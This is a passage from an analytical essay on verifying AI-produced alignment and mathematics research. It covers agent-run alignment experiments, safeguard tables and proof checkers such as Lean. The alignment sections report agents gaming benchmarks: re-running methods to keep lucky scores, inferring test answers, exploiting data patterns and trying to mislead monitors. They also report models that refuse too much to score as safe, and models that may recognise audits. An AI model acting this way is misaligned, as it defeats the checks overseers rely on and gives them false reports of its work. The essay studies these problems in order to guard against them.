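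If the five findings share a single possible flaw, so that either all are sound or all are wrong, the chance that all five are sound is 82%, compared with 37% if their errors are independent. But when any one finding would be enough to establish the conclusion, sharing that possible flaw lowers the chance of having at least one sound finding from almost 100% to 82%.

Checking a sample of the findings gives limited reassurance. If a reviewer checks 5 of a report's 20 claims at random, and 5 of the 20 are wrong, the reviewer has an 81% chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the chance is 25%, yet that one error is enough to invalidate a conclusion that depends on all 20 claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends that checkers either do more checks as the number of claims grows or limit the length of the output.

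A team that needs all five findings can stop at the first failure. Full checks on all five would take 50 hours, but the team will need only about 35 on average, because it often finds a flawed one early. When the checks differ, their order also matters. According to a review by Ünlüyurt (2025), *Sequential testing problem*, the fastest way on average to run independent tests that must all succeed is to divide the time each test takes by its chance of failing and start with the lowest result. Suppose a finding must pass both a re-run, which takes 1 hour and fails 10% of the time, and an expert reading, which takes 10 hours and fails 30% of the time. The ratios are 10 and 33, so the re-run comes first, even though it fails less often. When the outcomes of tests depend on one another, finding the best order becomes computationally hard.

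### Which findings to check first

Stopping at the first failure helps with one conclusion, but the team also has to choose among findings that serve different purposes. A check has practical value only if it could change what the team does. Let q be the chance that the check changes the decision, L the cost of the wrong decision that it would prevent, and C the cost of the check, with both costs in hours of work. The check saves q × L hours on average, so it is worth doing if q × L is greater than C. When there are too few hours for every worthwhile check, the team should start with those that save the most per hour spent:

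priority = q × L / C

Suppose a training method has passed the first screen, which leaves an 18% chance that it is flawed. If the team only wants to try the method on another model, a failed trial wastes perhaps 2 hours. A 10-hour full check has a priority of 0.18 × 2 / 10 = 0.036, so each hour of checking saves about two minutes. The team should skip the check and run the trial.

Now suppose that the team is ready to release a model because the method has supposedly removed a dangerous behaviour, and that a mistaken release would cause a loss equivalent to 10,000 hours. The same check on the same finding has a priority of 0.18 × 10,000 / 10 = 180. The 10,000 is a guess, but the check is worth doing if the loss would be more than about 56 hours.

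The chance that a check changes the decision can be much lower than the chance of a flaw. If other evidence would justify the release anyway, the check has no value for that decision, however serious the subject. If there is a one in ten chance that the release depends on the finding, the priority falls from 180 to 18. The priority also depends on what the team would do without the check. A cautious team might hold the model back until someone confirmed the finding. The check would then change the decision 82% of the time, by allowing the release, and the harm from the wrong decision would be an unnecessary delay.

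Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's method, which divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the finished product. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below. One television maker spent $0.30 to test each circuit when a bad one cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. About 0.015% were, and the needless tests cost the company $17.76 per television. In a department store, a $0.25 inspection could prevent a $500 mistake, so one error in 1,000 transactions was enough to justify inspecting them all.

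For the release decision, Deming's threshold is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%. The team could skip the full check only if precision were above 99.9%. Reaching that precision would take five independent screens, all as good as the first one, and together they would reject 41 of the 100 sound findings.

Deming's rule assumes that a test of the finished product will reveal any bad part. This assumption often fails in alignment research, because later tests may never reveal a flawed safety finding. L should then include the losses from everything people build on the error before someone notices it. Deming's method also requires enough inspection to confirm that the defect rate is stable, even when the rule calls for no inspection. A research team similarly needs to fully check a few randomly chosen findings, including rejected ones, to estimate its catch rate and pass rate. Small samples give imprecise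 estimates. If 8 of 10 accepted findings hold up, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Work on replication supports the same ordering. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) defines the replication value of a claim as the value of knowing whether it is true multiplied by the present uncertainty about it, and then compares the gain from replicating with the cost. In one illustration, uncertainty is 1 − 2|0.5 − x|, where x is the probability that the claim will replicate. This is twice the chance that a perfect check would change the mind of someone who goes with the more likely answer. By that measure, a 50% claim should be checked before an 82% claim of equal value. The order can reverse when some errors do much more harm than others. For example, a 95% finding that supports a release should be checked before a 50% finding that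 is only an idea to try.

The priority rule ranks individual findings. If a team instead wants to estimate error rates across several types of work, each further check of one type adds less information than the one before. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) therefore uses a square-root rule from survey statistics, in which the number of checks should be proportional to the square root of importance times difficulty divided by cost. A type of work that is four times as important should get twice as many checks. Taking difficulty into account gains little if all types are equally difficult.

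### Flawed findings as leads

The priority rule allows a team to use findings that are probably wrong. Suppose an idea has only a 20% chance of working, a trial takes 2 hours, and success would save 50 hours. The trial saves a net 8 hours on average (0.2 × 50 − 2), so it makes sense to run it without checking the idea first.

A finding can also be useful even if its claim is flawed. Someone who trains models on mathematics would still want the method from Wen and colleagues' project that failed on programming, even though the claim that it works in general is false. The code or data from a failed experiment may be useful in the next one.

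*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) compares two policies in a model scientific community. Researchers either replicate every finding before publication, or publish first and replicate only the findings that attract interest. The second policy produced knowledge with less effort, because researchers didn't replicate results that no one would use.

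Psychologists have argued over how far to take this. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Richard Shiffrin holds that readers ignore most unlikely results, and that following up the few important ones advances science whatever the outcome. E.-J. Wagenmakers replies that false findings can pollute a literature so badly that researchers no longer know what to follow up. The precision formula quantifies his concern. If 5% of leads are sound, a team runs 20 trials on average for each success, which is practical if a trial takes 2 hours but not if it takes 200. Shiffrin makes an exception for reports that matter for immediate benefit or harm to society, and evidence for releasing a model would qualify.

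A lead can become a premise without anyone deciding that it should. An agent reads an unchecked result in a shared forum and builds on it, other agents build on that, and soon an error in the result does far more harm than when it was only an idea to try. The team has to recalculate a finding's priority for checking whenever its use changes, preferably before much work depends on it. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* estimates the return on replicating a paper roughly like a famous one on Alzheimer's disease, with 3,600 citations after 15 years and a one-in-three chance of failing to replicate. In its model, a replication returns 59 times its cost if done three years after publication, 39 times after five years, and 9 times after ten.

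## View one: give agents only work a measurement can grade

A team can avoid much of the checking problem by giving agents only work that a measurement can grade. If the team keeps only the findings that score well on hidden data, the search can be worthwhile even when most findings are wrong, because a failed attempt uses only a little computing time and nobody has to read it. People can put their effort into designing the measurement instead. Suppose one attempt in fifty produces a method that works. Agents that make 150 attempts then have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a person only needs to look at the highest-scoring results.

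After he moved to Anthropic, Leike (2026) argued in *Alignment is not solved* that measurements can already grade a good deal of alignment research. Automated audits measure how well a production model behaves. Automated attacks measure progress on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be misaligned. For other areas, he proposed writing a rubric, letting agents optimise it, and refining it until it was hard to game. Agents may lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, but Leike would let them try many, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also admitted that his team had worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress, so the plan depends on how much useful work can be scored.

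### Weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues tested this idea directly in an April 2026 project. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a future model that knows more than they do. A student that only copies its teacher will repeat the teacher's mistakes. Researchers hope that the student can already answer correctly and that imperfect labels are enough to bring out this ability.

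The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

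Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, each in its own sandbox with a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a remote server that returned only the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

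The agents' methods were still simple enough for people to follow. One method estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, combined this with the untrained student's predictions, and trained the student on the corrected labels. This method achieved a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying such methods than they would have needed to invent them. OpenAI's original plan depended on this difference.

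The agents could run many more experiments than people could. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people who ran as many might have done better. That is plausible, but at $22 per agent-hour, agents can run experiments that no team would pay people to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, concludes that having many ideas might make up for a lack of taste, and that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

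### From 0.97 to no measurable gain

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on other subjects, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it still doubled the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming.

The production trial, whose half-point gain was within the noise, used the method with a PGR of 0.78. That method depends on the untrained student having clear preferences between answers, and on Anthropic's production data Claude Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspected its own implementation was at fault, because it had asked the model for a one-word choice without letting it reason first. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective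 one, but the full account identifies it as the 0.78 method. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would do in production.

The 0.97 was also measured on chat data that were not a true held-out test. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could use the test score to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. The later trials on mathematics and programming came closer to a held-out test.

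The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem usually being correct. Others kept the best score from many random runs, worked out test answers from the scores they received, or ran programs to see whether they worked instead of judging them as the task required. The team disqualified the results it caught. Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, and when the team blocked one, the agents found another. Limiting submissions stopped the behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

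Shortcuts based on patterns in the data are especially hard to screen out. In mathematics and programming, they also scored well on Wen and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests, which used harder questions or questions from a different source, evidently because the new questions shared the old pattern. To expose such a shortcut, a team needs a different kind of task. The researchers recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones.

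### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's next project put more obstacles between the agents and the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

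Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product, so an agent could not score well overall by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the three gaps, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes 90% of two gaps and none of the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

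A run for one failure used five agents for at most 48 hours. At $4 an hour each, the agents cost at most $960, about what the team paid a human researcher for six and a half hours. Computing time for training is extra. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The method the team selected for further testing kept its advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits.

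For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea, and the team implemented them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers proposed their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every earlier attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, and one round of feedback might have fixed some of them. Because of this difference in feedback, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas, or more time to develop them.

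In an early study within the same project, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it trained, using only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on Petri audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The released model had Anthropic's full alignment training, which covers much more than these ten failures, so the narrow gap does not mean the two were almost equally safe.

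### The best of 150 scores

The agents' winning score has another advantage over the human one, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Suppose 150 methods each truly close 20% of the gap, and the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so some methods score 15% and others 25%. The highest of the 150 scores will be about 33% on average. The method with that score is no better than the rest, and if the team tests it again on fresh questions, its expected score is 20%.

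Human ideas benefit from the same effect, but less. With about four ideas per failure, the best would score about 25% on average under the same assumptions. The agents would seem to beat the humans by 8 points even though every method was equally good. Running more agents would widen the apparent lead.

The 5 points are illustrative, but not extreme. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks average around 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7% of the remaining gap. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the error, and part of it affects every method equally because they all face the same questions. A bias of 13 points could not explain the best method's 82% on deception, but it would be a large part of the best method's 26% on sycophancy.

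The usual remedy is to choose a method on one set of data and report its result on another. Chen and colleagues took the top three methods for each failure and selected the one with the highest score on the held-out benchmark. Even choosing the best of three adds about 0.85 standard deviations to the score, or 4 points in the example, so they treated that benchmark as part of the selection. They used Petri as the test because they had not selected anything by its results.

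Agents produce the same bias deliberately when they re-run an unchanged method and report only the best score. One of the Claude agents described this practice in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Banning re-runs outright would be a mistake, because teams also repeat experiments to find out whether a high score was luck, and re-runs don't create this bias when the agent reports the average.

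### What each safeguard catches

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave every method a basic check but examined very few in depth. For each failure, they used the leaderboard to pick three candidates from about 160 proposals, narrowed these to one with the held-out benchmark, and tested only that one on the larger model and with the full set of audits. This is triage that uses a score instead of a reviewer's judgement to decide what to look at first.

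| Safeguard | Covers | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads the code | Every proposal | Use of test data or of a stronger model's answers | Imitation of a test that passes for ordinary data |
| Comparison of code and write-up | Every proposal | A program that does something other than its description | A bad idea with an accurate description |
| Write-up frozen before the results | Every proposal | Explanations that an agent fits to the score afterwards | Lucky scores |
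| Geometric mean on hidden questions | Every trained model | Gains on one benchmark only | Shortcuts that work on all of them |
| Check on general ability | Every trained model | A collapse in knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions | Smaller losses and untested abilities |
| Held-out benchmark | The top three | Methods that fit only the scored benchmarks | Related failures with a different cause |
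| Petri audit | The selected method | Improvements that disappear in open-ended conversation | Whatever the auditing and judging models overlook |
| Review of the agents' full records | Every method, after the run | Lucky re-runs and attempts to mislead the monitors | Cheating that leaves no sign in the record |

The two monitors save the most computing time because they reject a proposal before any training. The frozen write-up helps only when someone later examines a winning method.

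Chen and colleagues chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism in new settings. For deception, the mechanism is a model contradicting its own beliefs under pressure. The held-out benchmark deliberately excludes models that lie because someone instructs them to, which is a different problem. A finding that a method "reduces deception" is therefore sound for lying under pressure, but the method hasn't been tested on instructed lying.

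The review of full records flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Of these, 26 involved re-running an unchanged method, 10 involved copying the format of a benchmark, and 8 involved trying to mislead the reviewer (some involved more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, and the team selected none of them. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that an AI monitor noticed. The agents did not try hard to hide it, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the same review might catch less from agents that did.

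### Choosing what to measure

All of these safeguards assume that the benchmarks reward the right behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% and minus 12% on two others that the agents had not optimised for. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each using a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. A held-out score would have shown that these methods did not generalise, but the search would still have produced no method worth keeping.

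The easiest shortcut was to make the model refuse almost everything. Such a model seldom does anything harmful, so it gets a high safety score, but it is useless. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer across ten kinds of harm at once. Chen and colleagues expected this problem and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original did. The highest-scoring model reached 48 on their combined safety scale but failed this check. The best model that passed reached only 21.6, and it barely passed. Of the 73 models they rejected, 69 refused too much.

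Without that check, the model that refused too much would have topped the leaderboard with more than twice the eventual winner's score. The flaw would have been in the measurement, so reproducing the runs and comparing the code with its description would not have revealed it. People had to anticipate it. They also added checks for models that produced meaningless text, which a judge rates as harmless, and for models that showed signs of recognising an audit.

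Even with several benchmarks, a better score may not mean a much safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard for deception and prompt injection, using Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. The method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, worse than no training, while the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1, so reaching the middle of the leaderboard brought 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether improvement stops past the middle or only slows. If the pattern holds, a team should put less effort into the second half of the search and more into testing several good methods.

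The danger is greater when an agent also writes the test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour and tries to train it away. The agent guesses what kinds of question cause the failure, generates harmful and harmless examples of each kind, and sets aside the most unusual kinds as a test. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability. In the sycophancy experiment, the trained model failed 5.3% of the time on the agent's set-aside questions and 42% of the time on an outside benchmark, down from 68% before training. The two tests measure different things, so the gap between them is not a direct measure of overfitting. But a team that saw only the 5.3% would think the problem was almost solved, when the outside benchmark shows a real but partial improvement.

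People can extend the approach by finding a score for work that does not yet have one. *takes on automating alignment* proposes this as the first thing to try with any alignment task. For instance, agents that filter harmful examples out of training data could aim for the largest reduction in misalignment per example removed. The exact formula matters, because a filter could get an excellent ratio by removing one very harmful example and leaving thousands of milder ones. The team would therefore also need to set a minimum total reduction.

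### Who makes the safety argument

The main objection to this view applies even when the benchmarks are good. Irving and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automation collapse* that if people validate automated alignment research by experiment, they still have to show that the result is safe. They compare two plans. In the first, people write the safety method and AI systems fill in the details. In the second, agents search for a method, and people judge it by testing the models it produces. It seems that people wouldn't need to understand the method under the second plan.

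The second plan saves less work than it seems to. Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. People need a reason to believe this that covers the whole arrangement of agents, training and tests. Once they have one, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left the details to AI. This makes the second plan a version of the first, so it needs the same scrutiny.

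A model might pass every audit because it can recognise audits and behaves well only during them. Its results would then be little evidence of how it will behave in use. Chen and colleagues check the conversation for signs of such recognition, so they would miss a model that recognised the audit and gave no sign. More audits of the same kind will not help, so someone has to argue that such a model is unlikely or find another way to test for it.

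A team might reply that it does not fully trust its benchmarks, but that the benchmarks only need to withstand a limited amount of searching. According to Irving and colleagues, the team then needs an argument that the limit is low enough. Wen and colleagues' experience suggests this is hard to judge in advance, since a practical limit on submissions did not stop their agents from gaming the score.

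People could avoid the collapse by reading the agents' methods and reasoning themselves. That gives up much of the first view's appeal, which was that nobody would have to read most of the output, and the reading gets harder as the methods become less familiar. One reader of the post asked why this plan doesn't collapse too, since people would also need grounds for trusting their own reading.

Supporters of measurement can accept most of this. Irving and colleagues themselves say that a collapsed plan is not necessarily bad and might still allow much faster progress. One argument for a set of benchmarks can also cover every method that agents try on them, whereas 1,601 methods would otherwise each need their own check. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Bowkis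 and colleagues place the work of Wen's agents in an early stage of automation, where people still make the most important judgements.

Chen and colleagues' revisions to their paper show how much those judgements matter. In the earlier version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they credit "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead, and the title limits the claim to well-characterized failures. A person still decides what to specify. If a team relies on the benchmarks when deciding whether to release a model, the argument behind them becomes part of the evidence for safety, and someone has to check it closely.

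A more ambitious reply is that measurable work can help with work that can't be measured. Anthropic suggests that if agents find much better weak-to-strong methods, researchers could use those methods to train other agents to judge fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. But researchers can calculate the ceiling in the PGR formula only when they have correct answers, which they lack for the tasks where they most need help. They would have to infer that a method that works on tasks they can check also works on these.

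Leike answers that the first automated researcher does not have to be superhuman. People only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. At that level, they can still understand its work because the work is in their own field. The automated researcher would then take on the harder problem of aligning a much more capable system.

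It is uncertain whether there will be enough time for this. Carlsmith takes some comfort that research on making AI more capable, and science in general, also involve work that is hard to evaluate, so many people have a reason to solve the problem. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and the solutions may arrive too late to help with alignment. Chen and colleagues see a related problem with the measurements. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. Some of the more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and then each attempt will take much longer to score.

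## View two: rely on proofs a machine can check

Some researchers would put as much alignment research as possible into a form that a proof checker can verify, because a valid proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. A good score on a held-out test is evidence that a method works, but the method may still fail on the next case.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker reads definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, where every expression has one exact meaning. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even in Lean, the checker used for most recent AI mathematics, the author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof takes two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and must show that their sum is also a whole number added to itself. That number is k + m, so the proof rearranges (k + k) + (m + m) into (k + m)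 + (k + m), citing laws of addition that Lean has already checked. Lean compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

Only a small part of Lean, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so an AI model can look for one by guessing or searching at random. The model can also build on Mathlib, Lean's library of checked results. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), Mathlib covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate material.

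A submission can be logically valid and still prove something easier than the question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator holds its own trusted copy of the statement. To be accepted, a submission must prove exactly that statement, using the same definitions and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and the whole proof must pass a fresh check by Lean's kernel. A team has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in, but not the model that wrote the proof.

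A proof checker catches nearly every invalid proof, so it can make even a model that is usually wrong useful. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and only 10 are valid. A screen that catches 80% of the flawed proofs and passes 90% of the sound ones would accept 9 valid proofs and 198 invalid ones, a precision of 4%. Now suppose the model has to write its proofs in Lean and manages this for only half of its valid arguments. The checker accepts 5 valid proofs and no invalid ones. Even if a bug let through one in every 10,000 invalid proofs, precision would be 98%. The team loses a few good results but has only 5 proofs to read instead of 207.

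### 700 problems without a proof checker

A Google DeepMind project shows how much work people have to do when no such program checks the model's proofs. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 run of an agent named Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in AI verifier selected the answers that looked correct.

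| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that looked correct to the AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem that Erdős intended | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 4 |

Even after the verifier had removed most of the output, 137 of the 200 graded answers (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. A team of mathematicians, most working outside their specialities, quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27. Specialists then examined those closely and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct result was new. The paper credits 18 of its authors with mathematical contributions.

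Four of the five mathematicians who graded one answer accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without enough rigour. They could not settle the disagreement by debate, so the team used the answer from another run.

The team spent more effort finding out whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it than checking the mathematics. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to four during this search. Of the 13 meaningful answers, five pointed to a published solution and four rediscovered one. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the remaining four deserved its own research paper.

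A proof checker would have removed only some of this work. If it had rejected all 137 flawed answers and accepted all 63 correct ones, the share of meaningful answers would have risen from 6.5% to 21%. The other 50 correct answers solved problems that Erdős had not meant to pose.

AI verifiers that read ordinary prose can do better than Aletheia's. In *QED* (2026), a verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts later agreed with all 17 verdicts. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. With Lean, a team doesn't have to estimate this rate again for every model and subject.

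### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten problems from their own unpublished research under the name First Proof. They already knew the answers, so they avoided most of the trouble with misread questions and solutions that already existed. People still had to judge whether the AI systems' proofs were right, and their verdicts changed.

OpenAI's chief scientist first said six of its model's ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Six days after posting them, the company lowered the count to at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company had thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving,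 mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. An earlier Scientific American article described most of the public's submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

The organisers made the grading much stricter for a second set of ten problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 answers from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

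The referees often found that answers explained routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest ones. Some answers claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A referee has to notice such a gap and decide whether an expert could fill it, whereas Lean rejects the proof until someone has filled it.

### Open problems with every proof checked

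In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom turned the Erdős problems into a test graded by Lean. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One solution took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. Including failed attempts, each solution cost about $10,000. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

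With a 3% success rate, ordinary review would take a great deal of time. Checking Aletheia's 212 candidates occupied a team of mathematicians, whereas nobody had to read the failed attempts on Bloom's list to know they had failed. The 3% rate probably understates what the models can do, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Mathlib lacks many results from the research literature, so a model must first prove any it needs.

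People did most of their work before the models started. Volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 of the conjectures into Lean for a public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. After the test, he wrote informal explanations of the five solutions, but he describes them as placeholders until experts have properly understood the proofs.

### A certificate before an explanation

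A team can make use of the time between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in the late 2000s that any polynomial of a certain type has at least one variable with a noticeable influence on its value. A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is such a polynomial in the bits of its input. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter. In that case, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need.

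The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) built a system that proved the conjecture in 2026, using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it. When PSI announced the result on 6 November, four experts at Stanford had been reading the proof and were preparing a shorter version for other specialists.

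Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. In 2019 he had written about an earlier human attempt that turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts that October included many more results that people had yet to understand. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Lean had checked the proof, but Aaronson thought that nobody yet understood almost any of the proofs in the release (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts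 were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which a proof checker would have caught.

A team that only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it as soon as Lean accepts the proof. Experts can read the proof later to learn a technique or find out whether the argument works under weaker assumptions. The team can therefore reserve the experts' time for the proofs whose ideas look most useful.

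### What an accepted proof can still get wrong

Lean's certificate guarantees that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that someone still has to ask whether the statement expresses the intended problem and whether the result is new.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, one of the most careful projects of its kind, contained a mistake in the statement it set out to prove. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) recount in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the intended statement bounds the density inside a sphere of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, with one constant c for every arrangement. The project's version allowed a different c for each arrangement. The error was mild, because c/r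 still shrinks to zero for any single arrangement as r grows, but the checker did not catch it.

Sometimes the original statement of a problem is wrong. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the website stated it, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, a mistake that a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved.

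A formal proof can also repeat a known result. Aletheia found a counterexample that settled Erdős problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with the help of Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. The problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In alignment research, repeating a result wastes effort and denies someone credit, but it doesn't harm a team that relies on the result.

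Trivial readings of a problem cause more trouble. Aletheia's instructions left out the website's conventions, so it often took a technical term in a different but valid sense and answered an easier question. Feng and colleagues also mention problem 124, where a flaw in the wording made the answer follow trivially from published work. A formal statement must use one meaning, and the choice can decide the answer. Part of problem 741 involves "density", a word with several technical senses. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an agent that wrote its proofs in Lean disproved the claim in one sense and proved it in another. In a third sense, the question is still open.

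Misstated problems are also likely to be over-represented among the solved ones. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures about number sequences, Adamczewski notes that wrongly formalised conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correctly formalised ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements misstate the original problem, and agents solve 40% of those but only 3% of the rest. They would solve 20 misstated problems and about 29 correctly stated ones, so about 41% of the accepted proofs would be for misstated problems, even with a flawless checker. The true share may be much lower. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no errors in the formal statements, which suggests an error rate of at most about 7% for that set.

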